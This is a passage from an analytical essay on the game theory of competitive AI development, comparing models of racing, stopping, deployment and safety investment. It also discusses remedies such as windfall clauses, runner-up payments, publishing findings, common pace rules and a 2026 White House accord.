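The 12 percent chance of catastrophe when speed does not affect the prize assumes that labs also have no customers to lose. A real lab that took 55 months instead of 18 would probably lose many customers. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how dangerous competition for customers could be even without a final prize, since the firms in its model divide profits continuously.

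In the model, two firms each advance their technology by one step per unit of time until they stop for good. Advancing brings a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends but their profits continue.

In their leading example, each step raises the value of a firm's technology at rate β, and the firm receives a share of that value. A firm that is one step ahead has e^γ times its rival's share, so γ measures how sensitive shares are to a lead. When the firms are level, another small step also raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of γ/2. The firm's profit therefore grows at the rate β + γ/2 per step if the rival stays where it is. A further step is worthwhile as long as this rate exceeds the hazard, which starts at λ₀ and grows at rate g. The two are equal at the technology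 level

(1/g) × ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]

Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm exceeds this ceiling if each sees immediately when the other stops. They also derive a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The table uses their values of 0.3 for β, 0.2 for λ₀ and 0.4 for g. The chances of disaster follow from the total hazard accumulated up to each level.

| Sensitivity of shares (γ) | Share of a firm one step ahead | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster |
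|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 45–58% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44–78% |

When shares respond strongly to a lead, the ceiling more than triples and the chance of disaster at least doubles. At γ = 1, the firms reach the ceiling in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh work out, where one firm has the role of stopping first. Share rivalry is therefore mild only if customers are slow to switch to the better product.

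The rule for dividing profits in this model has the same mathematical form as Gan's rule for winning the prize. As with spending, whether one firm takes everything may matter less than how much a small lead improves a firm's expected reward. Nobody has estimated γ for AI companies, although Anthropic's rapid revenue gains on OpenAI suggest that it is not close to zero.

The model is an imperfect test of rivalry without a prize, however, because stopping is permanent. A firm that is ahead when development ends keeps its larger share forever, which is a modest form of lasting lead. In an ordinary market, a rival could resume work and catch up, so a lead would be worth less.

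Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after both firms stop, as it might if the models already in use could cause the disaster. Stopping then prevents only the added danger from further progress, so a severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level would prolong the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 0.1, the ceiling stays at 1.0 when γ is 0 but disappears when γ is 1.

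A larger market share for the first firm to release can also be enough to make firms rush. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. A firm that releases early gets more of the market, but an unsafe system causes harm until its owner withdraws it. Both firms may release early even when their combined profits would be higher if both waited. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because the systems will then probably be either both safe or both unsafe. If a firm waits and its system turns out to be safe, it can therefore expect a strong rival.

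Choi and colleagues find the opposite problem at higher levels of risk. Each firm would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe, so too few release early, judged by their joint profit. An irreversible catastrophe would leave little room for this sort of learning. But for ordinary failures, competition for customers can make firms too slow as well as too fast.

### When firms stop together

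In the model with permanent stopping, two rivals that want to keep their market shares can still stop at the same moment. Suppose both reach the ceiling and one stops. The other could take a larger share by continuing, but that gain would no longer outweigh the risk of disaster, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will not leave it behind.

The two firms cannot plan to stop together at a lower level, even though they might both prefer it, because if one stopped there, the other would gain by going further. Visible stopping therefore limits the race, but competition still pushes firms to the ceiling.

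Stopping first is much riskier when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops loses market share while the other continues, and the danger remains. If detection is slow enough, each firm does best to keep going if it expects the other to. Racing until disaster strikes is then an equilibrium, although there may be another in which both stop.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard so that a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average. Stopping together at once would be worth about eight and a half times as much to each firm as racing forever. Even so, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if detection takes more than 15 units on average. That threshold is 15 times the average time to disaster, so two firms facing such a high risk could cooperate with fairly poor monitoring. Lower risks or larger gains from progress would require faster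 detection.

Faster detection can also make cooperation harder if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance its rival would ever stop. If detection takes three units of time on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes one unit, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a quick response is worthwhile only when detection takes less than about half a unit.

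Armstrong and colleagues found that information about skill made races more dangerous in their model. A team that learned it was weak or nearly level had a reason to gamble, and teams couldn't respond to each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, learn about each other's conduct and can respond to it. Gan's labs can't respond, like Armstrong's teams, because each chooses one pace for the whole period. They may therefore race harder than real labs that can watch each other and adjust.

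In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety. The two main patterns of behavior are racing and keeping pace with safety. When the hazard is low, only racing can last. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. When the hazard is high, only keeping pace can last. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier, but firms may still race even when safety can advance almost as fast as the technology.

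In the same model, secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm whose improvements stay hidden until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Unreleased models at today's AI companies could have this effect.

### When losing is worth nothing

Cooperation is no longer possible in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), where the prize for leading is almost the whole reward and each player expects its rival to deploy if it does not. Two players, which could be countries or firms, decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence. The system is worth A and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise both players lose C. If it is safe, the leader keeps most of the value and the follower receives a share f, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

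The leader's payoff is (1 − f)pA − (1 − p)C − I

The follower's payoff is fpA − (1 − p)C

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)C, is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels, and the player prefers to lead once the system's value reaches

A = I/[(1 − 2f)p]

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player 100, and the follower gets nothing. A player will then deploy if the prize A is at least 20, although it breaks even on average only if A is 120. If A is 60, the leader expects to lose 30, but the follower expects to lose 50. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, even though both would prefer that nobody did.

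Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the region would run from 20 to 1,020, because the larger loss would make deployment a worse idea but wouldn't make the players more willing to wait.

The danger can even make a player hurry more if it thinks its rival is less careful. In the same example, suppose the player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss by 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so it will go ahead however little the system is worth. If each player thinks the other is less careful, both will rush. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google.

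The cancellation depends on what the rival does when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys immediately with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting cannot make anyone safer. If the rival might also wait, the player would compare leading with a future in which safety research has had more time. Tan acknowledges that in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, which is set before a race begins, cooperation is stable when the danger is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan's own result applies to a race already under way. It is convincing for a player who is sure that its rival is about to deploy, but AI companies can seldom be sure of that.

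A firm that depends on sales has another reason to be careful, because customers may leave if its product is unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build competing products on one company's language model and lose reputation or face fines when it makes mistakes. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it cannot charge for all the benefit its customers get. The analysis covers failures such as bad advice and toxic replies, but not catastrophes. A decisive-advantage prize offers no similar reward for care, because it goes to the firm that gets far enough ahead, and that firm's customers may then have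 no alternative.

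## Ways to shrink or share the prize

Firms have some reason to be careful because of their customers, but a decisive-advantage prize mostly encourages them to hurry. Several proposals would weaken this incentive by changing one part of the hybrid payoff.

### Giving the winnings away

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A firm that signs one promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If the winner must give away a share τ of the prize, firms that care only about their own money will each spend

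x\* = (n − 1)[V + (1 − τ)qD]/n²

In the earlier example, three firms compete in a $9 billion market with a 10 percent chance of a $900 billion prize. If the firms pledge half of the prize, each one's spending falls from $22 billion to $12 billion. If they pledge 90 percent, it falls to $4 billion.

However, firms like these would not sign unless they placed some value on the donations, because a pledge of half would also cut their expected profit, from $11 billion to $6 billion. If a firm values each donated dollar at v dollars, whichever firm gives it, the clause adds vτqD to its payoff and subtracts τqD/n². All the firms then gain by signing together if v is more than 1/n², or about 11 cents with three firms. The threshold is low because the firms would otherwise have spent two thirds of the expected prize racing for it.

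In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied how a pledge affects safety by adding a windfall clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing to a rival. Bova and colleagues' "donation enmity", written d here, similarly measures how much a firm minds making the donations. It is 0 if the firm likes giving the money away as much as keeping it, and 1 if giving it away is as bad as a disaster.

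The money goes to the same causes whoever wins, so a pledge makes losing more like winning. Enmity falls from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

When everyone's skill is public, lower enmity makes the leader more careful, since its safety level is its lead divided by enmity. In the table, the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity starts at 0.8 and donation enmity is 0.4.

| Share pledged | Enmity with the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
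|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader gives away most of its winnings and still ends up better off, because it is much more likely to have any. Bova and colleagues show that whenever a clause can benefit the leader, the leader prefers the smallest pledge that makes it completely safe, which is 83 percent in this example.

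Firms that sign before they know who is ahead will accept a full pledge if donation enmity is below 1 minus their expected payoff without the clause. For two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 2, this limit is about 0.4. The limit rises when more competitors, higher enmity or more closely matched skills make the race more dangerous. In the three-firm example, where a 10 percent belief in the prize gives an enmity of 0.97, the limit is about 0.91 if maximum skill is 1, so the firms would sign if they valued the donations even a tenth as much as winning.

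Once the firms know who is ahead, the limit becomes 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without a clause. A leader that would be completely safe anyway has nothing to gain from signing. This could be a serious obstacle, because in the design Bova and colleagues recommend, the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins. This condition protects a firm from being the only one bound by the pledge, but it also lets any one competitor block the clause.

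A more basic problem is that the pledge slows the race only if firms expect the winner to honor it. If they think there is an even chance that the winner will honor a 90 percent pledge, each spends $13 billion, compared with $4 billion if they are certain it will. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The more decisive the advantage, the more the pledge is needed and the less a court or government could do to enforce it.

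Bova and colleagues answer that a credible clause benefits firms so much that they have a strong incentive to find a way to commit to it. That incentive disappears once a firm has won. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to abandon the clause when they learn their positions during the race, but this is weak evidence of what a winner would do once it no longer has to worry about the race.

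Even a pledge that everyone trusts would leave some reasons to race. The model assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize, which is easier with profits than with military or political power. A pledge also doesn't slow a firm that races because it fears exclusion. In the earlier example, two firms share a market worth 100 and each expects to lose 300 if the other wins, so each has a stake of 400 and spends 100, even if the winner gives away the whole prize.

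### Paying the runners-up

A reward for losing firms can reduce that fear. If every loser receives K, a firm competes only for the difference between winning and losing, so D − K replaces D in the spending formula. Suppose the winner in the three-firm example keeps $500 billion of the prize and the other two get $200 billion each. Each firm then competes for $300 billion and spends about $8.7 billion instead of $22 billion, and its expected payoff rises from $11 billion to about $24 billion.

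This works only if the runners-up receive a fixed amount. As shown earlier, dividing the prize in proportion to spending leaves spending at $22 billion, because firms can still get a larger share by spending more. A fixed reward also reduces spending when firms race out of fear. If the two fearful firms expected the loser to receive 200 in compensation, each would spend 50 instead of 100.

But a generous reward for losing may attract firms that never intended to win. In the three-firm example, a runner-up can expect $20 billion from the reward even if it spends almost nothing. The organizers would have to limit the reward to existing competitors or require a minimum effort, and they would still need a way to make the winner share.

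Firms may also race harder if they have to earn the smaller reward through research. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, models the race as an all-pay contest. When the winner takes everything, only the most competitive teams take part, so few are likely to compete. Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize for a result that falls short of the dominant AGI. They find that this prize makes some team more likely to reach the dominant AGI, and conclude that public control becomes more urgent.

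In the hybrid payoff, an intermediate prize of this kind works like extra market revenue. If it were worth $9 billion on average and the three firms divided it in proportion to their spending, each would spend $24 billion instead of $22 billion. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using government purchasing to encourage teams to cooperate. A tax on the winner would have the same effect on D as a windfall clause without needing the firms' consent, but a government would have to be strong enough to collect it.

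### Publishing every finding

Firms would also stop racing for the prize if going faster did not improve their chances of winning it. Gan considers a case where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so effort would no longer affect the chance of winning. In the hybrid payoff, this is like reducing the sharpness of the contest to zero.

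Publishing findings would also correct the labs' tendency to ignore the danger they create for one another. When three labs keep their findings private, a lab that takes an extra month is delayed by the full month but achieves only a third of the possible reduction in danger. If the labs publish, the same restraint delays everyone by about a third of a month and still achieves a third of the reduction, so the lab weighs delay against danger in the right proportion.

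The labs would then accept another month of delay on the same terms as under a common rule. In Gan's main example, they would slow to the coordinated pace and put an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50 percent. Monitoring how much computing power each lab uses for safety would not have this effect, because it makes no findings public.

Gan says that immediate, complete publication is an ideal that real releases fall short of. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until it publishes. With Gan's numbers, a four-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 40 percent. A lab can also keep some research private while using everything the others publish, which gives it a reason to speed up again. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Domestic labs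 could share findings only among themselves, but someone would have to stop them from leaking abroad.

The model also omits income from customers. A lab that gave away its discoveries might struggle to charge enough to pay for its research, including safety research. The model also leaves out the harm that people could do deliberately with published methods, because the danger it represents is loss of control over AI. These omissions make publication look better than it probably is.

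### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei asked the industry to advance AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Gan's model gives a rough idea of what one lab could achieve if it alone followed this advice. It starts with three labs that each put 50 percent of their computing power into research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

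| Research share after slowing | Rivals' response if one lab slows | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance of catastrophe if all slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a common rule would. Even a mild common rule does more than one lab almost stopping its research. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, compared with 57 percent when only one lab almost stops.

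When one lab holds back, the rivals in the table slow down somewhat, but real ones might speed up. The restraint improves the rivals' odds of winning. If the prize is very large compared with the base value B that every lab keeps, a lab with good odds gains less from improving them further, so it slows down. If the prize is smaller, better odds increase the gain from extra speed, so it speeds up. For a small act of restraint, the response changes from speeding up to slowing down when the prize passes N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs. That is three times B with three labs and eight times B with four. The prize in Gan's main example is exactly at this threshold, so the rivals respond only when the restraint is large.

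A promise by all the labs to go slowly would not hold without enforcement. At the pace set by the common rule, another month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent a racing lab would require to justify waiting. Each lab would gain by speeding up again, especially if it could do so secretly.

Enforcing a common rule also raises legal questions, since competitors that agree to limit their research may break antitrust law. Gan thinks regulators could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A national rule would not bind foreign labs, so domestic firms might still fear being shut out.

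### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Some industry leaders had recently called for slower development, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

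The document runs to two pages, including the signatures. As quoted and paraphrased in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and that keep them from hacking other systems
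- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

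The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how broad their own oversight will be.

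Gan objects that the accord does not address speed. It leaves V, D and q unchanged and does not limit how much computing power a lab devotes to research. In the model, the labs therefore race exactly as before, and would even if Congress made all four layers compulsory.

The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, although the labs in Gan's model would offset part of the gain by speeding up. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of computing power, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 68 percent. With a 25 percent safety share, the chance would be 54 percent in a race and 4 percent under a common rule.

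This is a good argument that the accord will not slow development, but a weaker one that it will do little for safety. Gan's model does not measure how well audits work, and an auditor might stop a dangerous model that more safety research would have missed. If companies ever accepted a speed limit, outside auditors could also check whether they were obeying it. For now, the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little about one another from the audits.

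### Changing what firms believe

Information that makes the prize seem less likely could slow the race without a treaty or a payment, since each firm would cut its spending in its own interest. In the three-firm example, lowering every firm's belief in the prize from 10 to 5 percent would cut each firm's spending from $22 billion to $12 billion, the same reduction as a trusted pledge to give away half the prize. The table shows what happens if some firms stop believing in the prize altogether while the others keep their 10 percent belief.

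| Firms that stop believing | Total spending |
|---|---|
| None | $66 billion |
| One | $49.5 billion |
| Two | $8.6 billion |
| All three | $6 billion |

Persuading only one firm has a limited effect because the other two still compete with each other. Once two firms are persuaded, the remaining believer faces no serious competition and can spend much less. But it would also have about 91 percent of the market, which might make the other two reconsider.

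Firms would lower q only if the evidence came from someone they trust. A company has reasons to mislead its rivals about how long leads last, so an independent evaluator with access to unreleased models would be more convincing. It could measure how long other developers take to match a breakthrough after its discovery, including breakthroughs that are never made public. If the delay stayed short even as AI took over more of the research, firms would have good reason to lower q. But the evaluator might find that leads were starting to last, and publishing that result would make the race worse.

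Public talk of a leader that nobody can catch may also raise q, even if the speaker lacks good evidence. In the three-firm example, each percentage point of belief adds $2 billion to every firm's spending. Bova and colleagues mostly use the term "TAI competition" (TAI stands for transformative AI) because they share the concern that talk of an AI race could encourage one.
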